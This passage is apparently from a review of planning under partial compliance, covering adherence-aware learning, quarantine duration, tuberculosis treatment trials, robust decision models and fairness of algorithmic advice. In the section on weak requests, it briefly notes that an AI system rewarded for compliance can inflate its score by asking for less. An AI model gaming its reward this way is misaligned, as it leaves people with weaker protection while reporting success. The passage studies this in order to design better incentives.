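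The paper ends by proposing a better policy, which gives precise advice at the exits where players lose most, broad advice where planning ahead matters, and no advice near the destination. The idea is sensible and the data came from real people, but no one has yet played the game with this policy, so the improvement is still a prediction.

### Learning how people respond

All of this assumes the planner knows how people respond. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, drop part of that assumption. Q-learning is a standard method for finding a good policy without knowing how actions change the situation. For each state s and action a, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking that action in that state, and after each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed.

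Faros and colleagues change the target of that movement to allow for partial compliance:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + λ · (θ̂ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + (1 − θ̂) · Q(s′, b′)) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the step size, and b′ is the baseline action in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the maximum, which assumes the person will take the best action next time. The estimate θ̂ is the share of recommendations the person has followed so far.

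The numbers provably converge to the right values if the compliance level is constant, the planner knows the baseline, and the baseline always gives the same action in the same state. If the baseline varied, an action that matched the recommendation could be compliance or coincidence. The step size α must also shrink over time in a particular way. The simulations fixed α at 0.9, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the reported runs.

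Those runs used simulated people in two problems, a shop deciding how much stock to order and a version of the machine-repair problem. When θ was between 0.5 and 1, the new method beat both ordinary Q-learning and the baseline. Below 0.5, it was only slightly better than the baseline, as expected when people ignore most of the advice.

The method would be hard to use in an outbreak. To learn, it must sometimes recommend an action that looks inferior to see what happens. It also needs time, taking up to 100 steps for the simulated machine and up to 10,000 for the shop. If a city makes one decision a week, 100 steps take almost two years.

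Ma and colleagues avoid experimenting on people by learning from records of past responses. They also learn the consequences of the whole compliance function, not just θ. In their driving example, a central computer stores millions of records of how drivers reacted to each of the five recommended accelerations. The planner retrieves a batch of 60 reactions to one recommendation, estimates the average loss, and selects which recommendation to query next. It favors recommendations that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in its estimates. After 100 batches, it picks the recommendation with the best cautious estimate.

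To protect the drivers' privacy, the computer adds random noise to every record before sending it. The planner can correct its estimates for the known average noise without recovering any individual reaction. This is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the data the planner receives. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger privacy.

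More noise improves privacy but makes the advice worse. At the lowest noise level in the simulation, ε was 15.6, which allows a factor of about six million and protects almost nothing. At the highest, ε was 0.45, a factor of about 1.6, but the planner chose noticeably worse recommendations. Ma and colleagues find that beyond the middle level, where ε was about 1.9, extra noise added little privacy but sharply increased errors. The protection applies to single records, so a driver who appears in the data hundreds of times gets much less.

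Sometimes the planner can skip the data. Suppose it knows that people ignore any recommendation at most a share κ of the time. Let Δ be how much worse an action is than the best action, and D the gap between the best and worst. The planner can rule out recommending the action if

(1 − κ) · Δ > κ · D

The left side is the least that people who comply would lose, and the right side is the most that people who don't comply could make up. With 90% compliance, this rules out everything except +0.5, the best action, so the planner needs no records. Three of the five options remain at 80% compliance, four at 65%, and all five at 45%.

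The best advice also changes abruptly in this example. Given the driver responses that Ma and colleagues specify, it is best to advise holding the current speed when compliance is below about 79%, and accelerating by 0.5 above that. The planner often picked the wrong option at 80%, but this made little difference because the expected losses were 0.897 for holding speed and 0.894 for accelerating.

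Ma and colleagues prove a limit on the planner's error that shrinks as the planner sees more batches. With the simulation's settings and no prior knowledge of compliance, however, the limit after 100 batches is still larger than the gap between the best and worst actions, so it guarantees nothing. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from the simulation, which uses synthetic drivers and covers one decision in one traffic situation. The drivers' responses never change, and the records match the true probabilities exactly.

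It also relies on a lot of data. The simulation used 3.2 million records for each recommendation, partly because a larger dataset hides each record better. With a hundredth as many, the highest noise level would give an ε of about 45 instead of 0.45, leaving the drivers with almost no protection. A city in the first weeks of an outbreak would have far fewer records than the simulation used.

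## Asking for less so that more people follow

When people follow some recommendations more readily than others, the planner in the previous section picks the one with the largest product of compliance and improvement. Often the planner can also choose how much to ask of people, such as how many days to stay in quarantine. A smaller request does less good for each person who follows it, but more people may follow it.

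Call the size of the request the demand, d. Let e(d) be the improvement over baseline behaviour when someone follows the request, and θ(d) the share of people who do. The planner chooses d to maximise

V(d) = θ(d) · e(d)

At the best demand, a small change in d makes no difference to V:

θ′(d) · e(d) + θ(d) · e′(d) = 0, which gives e′(d)/e(d) = −θ′(d)/θ(d)

The left side is the proportional gain in effect from asking for slightly more, and the right side is the proportional loss in compliance. If one more day makes a quarantine 4% more effective, the planner should ask for it only if the extra day deters fewer than about 4% of the people who would otherwise comply. At 50% compliance, that is a drop of two percentage points. The condition fails where compliance drops suddenly. If employers pay for five days of sick leave, many residents may accept five days and refuse six, and the best request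 may be exactly five days.

Suppose a 14-day quarantine is worth 100 for each person who follows it, and half of people do, so it yields an average of 50 per person. A seven-day quarantine worth 75 does better only if more than two-thirds of people comply. If 80% already followed the longer one, it would yield 80, and the shorter one could not do better because it would yield only 75 even with full compliance.

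This calculation treats people who leave early as if they had done nothing. Suppose instead that everyone who does not finish the 14 days stays at home for the first seven. The 14-day quarantine then yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 75 = 87.5. If the city cuts it to seven days and everyone complies, the yield falls to 75, although recorded compliance doubles from 50% to 100%. A planner therefore needs to know how long people stay at home as well as how many finish.

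### How long a quarantine should last

Ashcroft, Lehtinen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the impact of quarantine duration on COVID-19 transmission*, estimated e(d) from data on when infected people pass the virus on. In their main case, contact tracers reach someone three days after exposure, and she stays at home until day d. If she is infected, the share of her onward transmission that this prevents is

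e(d) = F(d) − F(3), where F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/6.127)^3.277)

F(t) is the share of transmission that happens within t days of infection. The table applies this formula to different release days, counted from exposure.

| Release day | Transmission prevented if she complies | Compliance needed, as a multiple of ten-day compliance | Highest ten-day compliance at which that is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
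| 10 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 82% | 1.10 | 91% |
| 7 | 70% | 1.30 | 77% |
| 6 | 52% | 1.75 | 57% |
| 5 | 31% | 2.90 | 34% |
| 4 | 13% | 7.1 | 14% |

Cutting the last few days from a long quarantine allows little extra transmission. Going from ten days to 14 prevents less than one additional percentage point of transmission, so the longer quarantine does worse if the extra days deter even one in a hundred of the people who would otherwise comply. Cutting days from a short quarantine allows far more transmission, and Ashcroft and colleagues consider release before day five infeasible. The multiples are uncertain, ranging from 1.08 to 1.55 for seven days and from 2.15 to 4.36 for five.

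A test makes a shorter quarantine easier to justify. If contacts test on day five and leave on day seven after a negative result, quarantine prevents 82% of transmission, so compliance has to rise by only about a tenth to make up for the shorter stay. The right length also depends on who is in quarantine. For travellers back from a week abroad, cutting ten days to five requires only 20% more compliance, because many caught the virus days before they came home and have already passed through part of their infectious period.

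Ashcroft and colleagues also found that, for traced contacts, release on day seven prevents the most transmission per day spent in quarantine. It would also maximise θ(d)e(d) if compliance were inversely proportional to the time spent at home. But moving release from day ten to day seven cuts the stay from seven days to four, so compliance would have to rise by 75%, and nobody has shown that people respond that strongly.

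*Quarantine and testing strategies in contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2* (Quilty, Clifford and colleagues, 2021) compared the 14-day quarantine then in force in the UK with shorter ones. It assumed that half of contacts follow the quarantine, whatever its length, and that 67% of people isolate once they have symptoms or test positive.

| Strategy | Onward transmission prevented |
|---|---|
| No quarantine, isolation once symptoms appear | 37% |
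| 7 days, no test | 46% |
| 10 days, no test | 54% |
| 14 days, no test | 59% |
| 7 days, then a rapid test | 50% |
| 7 days, then a laboratory (PCR) test | 54% |
| No quarantine, rapid tests daily for 5 days | 50% |

The middle estimates are less encouraging for a seven-day quarantine without a test than Ashcroft's, though the uncertainty is large (28% to 79% for the 14-day quarantine). Isolation after symptoms prevents 37% of transmission. The 14-day quarantine adds 22 percentage points to that, and the seven-day one adds nine. If those additions grow in proportion to compliance, seven days without a test would prevent only about 55% of transmission even if everyone complied. Ten days would prevent as much transmission as 14 if compliance rose from 50% to about 65%. The two papers probably differ because Quilty and colleagues assume that people stay infectious for longer.

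With daily testing, every contact has the small task of taking a test each day, and only those who test positive have to stay at home. In the model, five days of testing would prevent 80% of transmission if everyone who tested positive isolated. If the tests detect fewer infections than assumed and only the original 67% isolate, daily testing would prevent 43%.

### Did shorter quarantines raise compliance?

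There is little evidence that shorter quarantines led more people to comply. Quilty and colleagues suggest that a shorter quarantine might raise compliance, but they didn't measure this. Ashcroft and colleagues knew of no published analysis of surveillance data on the effect of quarantine length. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Kretzschmar and Müller, 2021), a commentary on Ashcroft and colleagues' paper, reports that compliance fell towards the end of 14-day quarantines, often because people couldn't afford to miss so much work. Many countries then cut the period to ten days. Kretzschmar and Müller thought that releasing contacts after six to eight days, if they test negative, would probably improve compliance.

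A fall in compliance towards the end of the required period is weak evidence for shortening it. People might comply fully with a shorter rule, or they might stay at home for about a week whatever the rule is. In the second case, a shorter rule would count more people as compliant without preventing any infections. Surveys that record only whether someone left home, like the CORSAIR figures for traced contacts, can't distinguish the two cases.

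The closest experiments replaced quarantine with daily tests. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reviews two randomised trials, both of which concluded that daily testing controlled infections about as well as isolating contacts, within a margin set beforehand. *Study‐design in pandemics* describes one of them, which involved 201 English secondary schools and colleges in 2021. In about half of them, contacts of a case could keep attending as long as their daily tests were negative. The margin was generous, since daily testing only had to rule out a 50% relative increase in transmission. Both trials support asking for less, but similar infection numbers don't show whether more people complied.

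### When stricter rules keep people from reporting

Contact tracing starts with people who report their symptoms, and a stricter isolation rule gives them a reason not to. *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing* (Lucas, Davis and colleagues, 2021) simulated this effect for a government that was considering legal penalties for breaking isolation. Each simulated outbreak started with 20 cases and counted as large if it passed 2,000 cases or was still going after 300 days. The simulations described here assume that tracers reach 60% of infected contacts.

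| Scenario | Share who isolate when asked | Share who report symptoms | Risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stricter rule | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Isolation rises a lot, reporting falls a little | 70% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Isolation rises a lot, reporting collapses | 70% | 10% | 6% |
| Isolation rises a little, reporting collapses | 30% | 10% | 7% |

In the last row, compliance looks much better while control gets slightly worse. Of 1,000 people with symptoms, 700 used to report and 70 of those isolated. Now 100 report and 30 of those isolate. A city that measures compliance only among people who report would see it triple, even though fewer than half as many people isolate and tracers hear about far fewer contacts.

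Requiring longer isolation was even less worthwhile in the model. When 70% of people reported their symptoms and those who isolated did so for one to 14 days, the risk of a large outbreak was 1%. Making them all isolate for 14 days didn't reduce the risk if reporting fell to 50%, and raised it to 6% if reporting fell to 10%. Some kinds of evasion did less harm. When the stricter rule led people to take their swabs carelessly, so that tests caught 35% of infections instead of 65%, raising isolation from 10% to 70% still halved the risk, from 6% to 3%.

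Lucas and colleagues had no good data on how many people a penalty would deter, so they ran every combination. They note that the evidence that penalties increase isolation is not strong. The UK introduced fines in September 2020, but so many other restrictions were changing that they doubted anyone could measure the effect. Sick pay and job protection look safer because they make isolation easier without discouraging anyone from reporting. Persuasion might do the same, but it has its own risks.

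### A shorter course of treatment

Medicine has better evidence, because researchers have randomly assigned people to longer and shorter courses of treatment. People with latent tuberculosis carry the bacteria without being ill, and drugs can stop the disease from developing. The usual treatment was a daily isoniazid pill for nine months, which only 30–64% of people finished. *Three Months of Rifapentine and Isoniazid for Latent Tuberculosis Infection* (Sterling, Villarino and colleagues, 2011) reports the PREVENT TB trial, which compared the nine-month treatment with 12 weekly doses of isoniazid plus rifapentine in 7,731 people.

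Of the people on the shorter weekly course, 82.1% finished, compared with 69.0% of those on the longer daily one. Tuberculosis developed in 7 of 3,986 people (0.19%) on the shorter course and 15 of 3,745 (0.43%) on the longer one. The shorter course was therefore at least as good at preventing tuberculosis and may have been better, although the difference in cases could be due to chance.

People who took every dose had similar results on both courses, with five cases among 3,376 people on weekly doses and six among 2,792 on daily pills. The other cases were two among the 610 people who missed some weekly doses and nine among the 953 who missed some daily pills. We would expect this pattern if the main weakness of the long course was that people didn't finish it. But there were few cases, and people who miss doses may differ in other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

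The two treatments differed in supervision as well as length. Health workers watched people take each weekly dose, while people took the daily pills on their own. Sterling and colleagues think both differences probably contributed to the higher completion rate. A later trial by Belknap, Holland and colleagues gave everyone the same 12 weekly doses. Potts reports that 87.2% of people finished under observation, 74.0% on their own and 76.4% on their own with reminders. That 13-point effect of supervision is as large as the whole gap in completion rates between the two treatments in PREVENT TB.

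People still seem more likely to finish shorter treatments. In a Seattle study of 393 patients, *Treatment completion for latent tuberculosis infection*, 85% of those on a three- or four-month course finished, compared with 52% of those on a nine-month course, and the difference remained after adjusting for how closely clinics monitored them. That study did not randomly assign patients, but Menzies, Adjobimey and colleagues (2018) did in *Four Months of Rifampin or Nine Months of Isoniazid for Latent Tuberculosis*. Completion was 15.1 percentage points higher on the four-month course, but both groups had four confirmed cases of tuberculosis. This is a reminder that more compliance doesn't guarantee less disease, although with so few cases the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

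It is also unclear what makes a treatment demanding. A one-month course of daily doses is shorter than a course of 12 weekly doses but involves more than twice as many doses. *Acceptability and safety of one versus three months of rifapentine and isoniazid* (Durovni, Cordeiro-Santos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 500 people in Brazil, who took all but the first dose on their own. Completion was 89.6% for one month and 84.1% for three, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers counted only people with traces of the drugs at both check-ups, the rates were 82.7% and 63.8%. Some of the wider gap may come from the timing of the tests, since the drugs are easier to detect in someone who takes them every day.

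*An open label, randomised controlled trial of rifapentine versus rifampicin*, a small London pilot, compared weekly and daily doses over 12 weeks. 21 of 27 people finished on weekly doses and 19 of 25 on daily doses. This hints that people mind the number of weeks more than the number of pills, but a trial of 52 patients is too small to establish that. *Initiation and completion rates for latent tuberculosis infection treatment*, a systematic review, found that completion rates were higher for shorter courses in most comparisons, but in one study fewer people finished the shorter course because of its side effects.

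### Relaxing the advice only where people would overrule it

A planner that can predict who will ignore a request can weaken it for those people alone. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, tried this in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. The algorithm is designed to waste as little space as possible, so the boxes are a tight fit. Workers didn't follow its instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually switching to a larger box, which takes extra time.

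Workers sometimes depart from the algorithm's instructions because they know better, like those who fitted foldable items into smaller boxes. In other cases, according to Sun and colleagues, the instructions are too awkward to follow exactly, or the worker would rather not try. The new algorithm predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and changed its advice for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new algorithm and 29.5% with the old one, a relative reduction of 19.3%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

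If the worker would have used the large box anyway, the gain is not having to try the small one first. But under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for 70.5% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm recommended a larger box, it probably wasted space on many orders that would have fit in the smaller one. The fall in packing time is a real benefit, but it does not account for the extra cardboard and space.

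The same problem would arise if a city offered a shorter quarantine to residents it expected to refuse the full one. If its predictions were as inaccurate as Alibaba's, only 30% of the residents it picked would have refused 14 days. With the earlier values, the 14-day quarantine would yield 70 in this group, and the seven-day one would yield 75 if everyone accepted it. The shorter offer would therefore help only if more than 93% accepted.

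### When the request becomes too weak

Almost everyone will follow a request to do nothing, so an AI system rewarded for compliance can raise its score by asking for less. Rewarding it for θ(d)e(d) removes that incentive if it has a good estimate of e(d) for the weaker requests. That estimate can be wrong even when a shorter version of the request has worked well for a related problem.

One example is active tuberculosis, for which the standard treatment lasts six months. Researchers want to shorten it partly to encourage adherence, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In *Four-Month High-Dose Rifampicin Regimens for Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, Jindani, Atwine and colleagues tested two four-month courses with higher doses of one drug to make up for the lost time. Outcomes were good for 93% of patients on the standard course and for 90% and 87% on the shorter ones. The shorter courses did not meet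 the trial's standard for being as good as the six-month one. The gap might be smaller in ordinary clinics if more patients abandon the six-month course there than in the trial, but a doctor would need evidence of that before prescribing a shorter one.

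## Planning when the level of compliance is unknown

To compare a 14-day quarantine with a seven-day one, a city needs some idea of how many people will follow each. In the first weeks of an outbreak, it may have no reliable estimate but still has to choose. It can use one of several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, but these rules sometimes lead to different plans.

### Expected value, worst case and regret

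Suppose the city has worked out what three options would earn at three levels of compliance.

| Option | Everyone complies (θ = 1) | Half comply (θ = 0.5) | Nobody complies (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious plan | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| Modest plan | 75 | 62 | 50 |
| Baseline behaviour | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last column is the same for all three, because a plan that nobody follows leaves people doing what they did before.

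If the city gives the three compliance levels probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected values are 74 for the ambitious plan, 68.6 for the modest plan and 50 for the baseline. If it considers the levels equally likely, the modest plan has a higher expected value than the ambitious one, 62.3 compared with 60. In general, the ambitious plan has the higher expected value only if full compliance is more than 1.28 times as likely as half compliance, which a city with no data can't determine.

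A planner who looks only at the worst case doesn't need probabilities. The ambitious plan's worst result is 30, while the modest plan and doing nothing tie at 50. The worst-case rule therefore can't separate those two, even though the modest plan is better at two compliance levels and equal at the third. The tie will arise in any problem where the planner considers zero compliance possible, since no plan's worst case can then be better than the baseline. The planner can break the tie by preferring an option that is sometimes better and never worse, or can look for evidence of a minimum level of compliance. If at least half of residents will comply, the worst results in the table become 30 for the ambitious plan, 62 for the modest plan and 50 for doing nothing, so the modest plan has the best worst case.

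An option's regret at a given compliance level is the gap between its reward and the best option's reward at that level. A planner using the minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret across compliance levels is smallest.

| Option | Regret at θ = 1 | Regret at θ = 0.5 | Regret at θ = 0 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious plan | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Modest plan | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
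| Baseline behaviour | 50 | 12 | 0 | 50 |

This rule selects the modest plan and puts it well ahead of doing nothing. A weakness of the rule is that anyone who can add proposals to the list can influence the choice, even with a plan the city would never adopt. Suppose someone proposes a reckless plan that would earn 110, 0 and 50. Its largest regret is 62, so the city would reject it. But it raises the best result at full compliance to 110, which raises the modest plan's largest regret to 35, and the rule now selects the ambitious plan.

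All three rules also depend on which compliance levels the planner includes. If the ambitious plan has two steps, and people follow each one independently with probability θ, its result falls to about 26.5 when θ is 0.36. That is lower than any result in the table, so calculating the whole response curve is safer.

### People who comply at the worst moments

Each column so far uses one compliance level for everyone and every step. It is more dangerous if people follow the advice when it does little good and ignore it when it matters. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study the extreme version, in which a person chooses her compliance separately for each state and each week to do as much damage as possible, but never goes below a minimum θ. They prove that the best plan against her is the one computed for a compliance level of exactly θ.

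The reason is visible in the planner's equation. With b as the baseline action and u as the person's chosen compliance,

v(s) = maxₐ min_{θ ≤ u ≤ 1} [u · q(s, a) + (1 − u) · q(s, b)]

If the recommended action a is better than b, she does the most damage by following it as rarely as she can, so u = θ. If a is worse than b, she does the most damage by following it every time. But the planner never needs to recommend anything worse than b, because it could recommend b itself, and then her choice of u would make no difference. So she always chooses u = θ, and the equation reduces to the one for a known compliance level. The same plan is best if she has to pick one level for each state, one for each week, or a single level for everything.

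This makes the planner's job easier, because it needs only a lower bound on compliance. If θ could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the plan made for θ = 0.5 has the best worst-case return. But a bound that is too low can reduce the actual return. In the new-drug example, a planner with a bound of 0.5 recommends the usual drug and gets a return of 0.50. If the doctor would have followed every recommendation, the planner could have got 0.55.

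The theorem applies only to the best plan for θ. The repaired plan from that example is not the best one at θ = 0.5. A doctor who complies at random half the time gets 0.40 from it. A doctor who picks the worst moments starts the new drug every time but follows the dosing advice only half the time, and gets 0.30. A simulation that assumes random compliance would miss this difference.

The minimum must also hold for every recommendation in every situation, so an average compliance rate can't replace it. Suppose a doctor receives 20 kinds of recommendation equally often and ignores only the dosing advice. Her overall compliance is 95%, but the minimum is zero. A planner that used 0.95 as the minimum would recommend the new drug, and every patient would relapse, giving a return of 0.05 instead of 0.50.

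The other requirement is that people who don't comply return to a known behaviour. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet relax this by letting the planner specify a range of possible baseline behaviours for each state and plan for the worst case. The calculation stays manageable if what someone does in one state doesn't limit what they might do in another. However, the planner loses its safest option, which is to recommend what people already do. If its estimate of their behaviour is wrong, recommending it could change that behaviour for the worse. Giving no advice would avoid this, if the system has that option.

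Some realistic patterns of compliance are much harder to analyse. People may be willing to change only a few habits, so suppose someone will follow a plan in at most k states. With 50 states and k = 10, there are more than 13 billion combinations of states in which she might follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that finding the most harmful combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Even getting within a certain fixed percentage of the answer is NP-hard. Solving this problem evaluates only one plan, which the planner still has to compare with others.

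The limit k makes the problem difficult because following the plan in one state uses up part of the person's allowance for the rest. Without the limit, she can decide separately in each state, and finding the worst case means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. A planner can solve this easier problem instead. It is more pessimistic than necessary, but a plan that does acceptably without the limit will do acceptably for every k.

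### When people do something the planner didn't foresee

Residents who ignore a stay-at-home notice might leave the city, which is neither the recommended action nor the baseline. Robust Markov decision processes deal with this kind of uncertainty by planning for a whole set of models, U. Each model has its own transition probabilities P and rewards r, and the planner solves

max_π min_{(P, r) ∈ U} E[Σₜ λᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

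It picks the policy with the best return under the worst model in the set. The hard part is deciding what belongs in U. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, build the set from errors in the action itself. In their first version, an adversary takes control with probability 1 − θ and does the worst thing possible. The value of a state is then

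v(s) = θ · maxₐ q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · minₐ q(s, a)

This is the equation for partial compliance, except that the worst action replaces the baseline action. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses the same setting but lets the adversary take control with any probability up to a limit, so here too the planner needs only an upper bound on that probability.

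In the second version, the adversary shifts every action part of the way towards one of its own choosing:

implemented action = θ · a + (1 − θ) · ā

With θ = 0.8, a recommended dose of 10 mg becomes 8 mg if the adversary's choice ā is zero. This version is closer to what happened in the pension experiment, where people moved about half the distance towards the AI's portfolio. Tessler and colleagues show that the planner may need to randomise in this version, while one definite action per state is enough in the first.

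Assuming the worst can lead to bad advice when the planner knows something about people's habits. In the new-drug example, a doctor left to herself handles the usual drug well and the new one badly. A planner that used the first version would assume that she mishandles both whenever she ignores advice. The new drug would then look no more dangerous than the usual one and slightly more rewarding, so the planner would recommend it at every compliance level above zero. At θ = 0.5, the real doctor would get 0.40 with this plan and 0.50 with no advice.

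Caution can also lower performance in practice. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to walk and run, then disturbed their movements. Each cell below gives the score without disturbance, followed by the score under the most damaging attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Tessler's method | Newer method |
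|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the older method lost 34% and 9% of the undisturbed score but did better under attack. On the other two robots, it lost most of the undisturbed score and also did worse under attack. In Tessler and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, training against an adversary improved performance even without disturbances. The new comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned the old one less carefully, but a gap this large suggests the older approach is at least fragile.

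The newer method limits how far the adversary can move each action, and its training rewards both ordinary and worst-case performance. The limit makes sense for a motor that pushes slightly too hard or a driver who accelerates slightly more than advised, but it does not cover a resident who refuses to isolate at all.

*Neetyabhas* (Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a simulated epidemic in a community of 1,000 people, about 10% of whom violate lockdowns. A planner revises its lockdown and vaccination dates every week. Ordinary learning methods did about as well as the robust ones when little noise was added to the simulation, but the robust methods did better with more noise. The evidence is fairly weak, since average rewards didn't separate the methods and Venugopalan and colleagues instead ranked them by a mixture of how high and how variable the outcomes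 were.

They also use the version that shifts actions, which poorly describes people who break a lockdown. Suppose the planner orders a lockdown from day 20, the adversary prefers day 100, and θ is 0.9. In the model, everyone then locks down on day 28. In a real city, 90% of people might stay at home from day 20 while 10% never do, which would produce a different epidemic.

### Advice that can't make decisions less fair

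The methods above are meant to protect the total result. If people follow a plan selectively, it can also fail by helping some groups more than others. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for recommendations that can't make a decision-maker less fair than she already was, whichever ones she follows.

Suppose that, among defendants who won't reoffend, a judge gives lenient sentences to 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants. An algorithm recommends leniency for 70% of each group, so it is fair by itself. But if the judge follows it only for white defendants, the rates become 70% and 40%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. If the algorithm had recommended leniency for 50% of each group, following it for either group alone would have cut the gap to 10 points.

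Ge and colleagues prove exactly when advice has this property. Let H(x, g) be the human's own probability of a favourable decision for someone of type x in group g, where x covers things like age and offence, and let A(x, g) be the algorithm's. Group 1 is the group the human favours. The advice can never widen the gap if and only if

- A(x, 0) ≥ H(x, 0) for every type x
- A(x, 1) ≤ H(x, 1) for every type x
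- the algorithm's own gap is no larger than the human's

The first two conditions mean that each recommendation the judge accepts either helps the disadvantaged group or takes something from the favoured one. The third stops the advice from creating a larger gap in the other direction. If either of the first two conditions fails for a single type, a judge who follows only the recommendation for that type will widen the gap.

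The guarantee requires knowing what people would decide alone, but not how they comply with advice. If the estimate of those decisions, H, is off by up to ε, the gap can grow by up to 4ε, so an error of two percentage points can widen the gap by up to eight. If the judge is already perfectly fair, the only advice that meets the conditions is to do what she would have done anyway.

Ge and colleagues tested this on 22,433 sentencing decisions from Virginia, which introduced a risk-assessment tool in July 2002 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. They estimated each judge's habits from decisions before the tool and pattern of compliance from decisions after it, then simulated other tools for 170 judges.

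| Simulated tool | Judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
| Most accurate that is fair by itself | 14% |
| Compliance-robust | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount |

The tool that was fair by itself also made 27% of judges less accurate. Virginia's actual tool seems to have made nearly every judge less accurate and less fair. The judges whose fairness fell most became less fair because they accepted lenient advice more readily for white defendants.

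The accuracy figures and the percentages for the other tools assume that judges would comply with a new tool in the same way as with the old one. The guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption. The data also don't include judges' private assessments of a defendant's risk, so Ge and colleagues infer them from sentences that were lighter than the guidelines recommended.

Sometimes no advice can meet the conditions, be fair by itself and be at least as accurate as the human. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of another would repay a loan, and the lender knows nothing else about the applicants. She estimates 90% and 5%. Raising the second estimate to 10% is more accurate and narrows the gap, so it is safe advice. But advice that is fair by itself must give both groups the same score. The best such score is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25, compared with about 0.09 for the lender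 alone. Ge and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that the algorithm be fair by itself. That seems right when a human makes the final decision, because applicants experience only that decision.

The guarantee has a drawback that this example does not show. If a judge is too harsh on a low-risk white defendant, the algorithm may not recommend more leniency for him, because the judge might accept that advice and reject similar advice for Black defendants. A gap can also shrink because one group does worse. A city that wanted to protect everyone would need a different measure, such as each district's infections compared with its own baseline.

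### Plans that people may leave unfinished

A city will often lack the data for any of these calculations, but it can still build a plan so that stopping halfway does little harm. The numbers in the tests below are invented, except those from the new-drug example.

It is useful if every combination of steps that people might carry out does at least as well as carrying out none of them. The plan then can't do worse than baseline behaviour, even if people choose which steps to follow in order to cause harm. A plan with 12 steps has 4,096 combinations, which a simulation can check one by one.

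The new-drug plan fails this test because starting the drug without the dosing advice leads to relapse. Suppose a fixed-dose version earns 0.06 in the second week instead of 0.1, but patients recover whatever the doctor does next. At full compliance, its return is 0.53, compared with 0.55 for the original, and it beats the baseline at every compliance level above zero. The original is better only if the doctor complies more than 96% of the time.

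A safe plan also puts reversible steps first. Suppose a city wants residents to use one large testing centre so that it can close ten small ones. Closing the small centres has a value of 20 if residents switch and −60 if they don't. The city could first keep everything open for a month, which lowers the value by 3, and close the small centres only if people have moved. This trial is better than closing them immediately unless the city is more than 95% sure that residents will switch.

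That assumes the trial measures compliance accurately. Some residents may keep using a small centre while it is open but would travel if it closed, so the trial could underestimate compliance. The effects of delay can also be irreversible. If infections double every week, a city that waits four weeks faces 16 times as many.

A plan that has to pass through a dangerous intermediate state should have a checkpoint just before that state. In the new-drug example, the pharmacy could release the drug only after the doctor has entered the whole dosing schedule. A patient on the new drug does 0.05 better than on the usual drug if the doctor follows the dosing advice, and 0.45 worse if she doesn't. If half of doctors would follow the advice, giving every patient the new drug leads to an average loss of 0.20. With a checkpoint that passes 90% of the doctors who would follow the advice and 5% of those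 who wouldn't, the average becomes a gain of about 0.01.

The gain is tiny because the new drug was only slightly better, so the checkpoint is mainly worth having if doctors are going to use the drug anyway. The checkpoint also has to be accurate: when half of doctors would follow the dosing advice, it must pass those who wouldn't less than one-ninth as often as those who would. Past behaviour can provide that accuracy only if some doctors are consistently more compliant than others. If each doctor's compliance is effectively random at every step, her record doesn't help predict whether she will comply at the next step, and the checkpoint has to secure that step directly, perhaps through a schedule entered in advance.

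The last feature is a fallback that works without anyone's cooperation. Suppose the city adds automatic air filters to the ambitious plan from the first table. The filters keep the result from falling below 50, but then subtract 5 from it at every compliance level. The plan now scores 95, 45 and 45 at the three levels. Its largest regret falls from 32 to 17, which is better than the modest plan's 25. With equal probabilities, its expected value is 61.7, almost the same as the modest plan's. But its worst case is 45, which is below the baseline, so a city that has promised never to do worse than the baseline can't use it. Other cities may accept a certain loss of 5 to avoid a loss of 20.

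Most fallbacks depend on compliance more than they appear to. Temporary hospital wards need nurses who agree to work in them, and the follow-up campaigns that prevent the rubella dip need governments to keep running them. Even automatic filters may lead residents who know about them to isolate less. The city should therefore test the fallback at lower compliance than it expects for the rest of the plan.

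## People who comply only when it suits them

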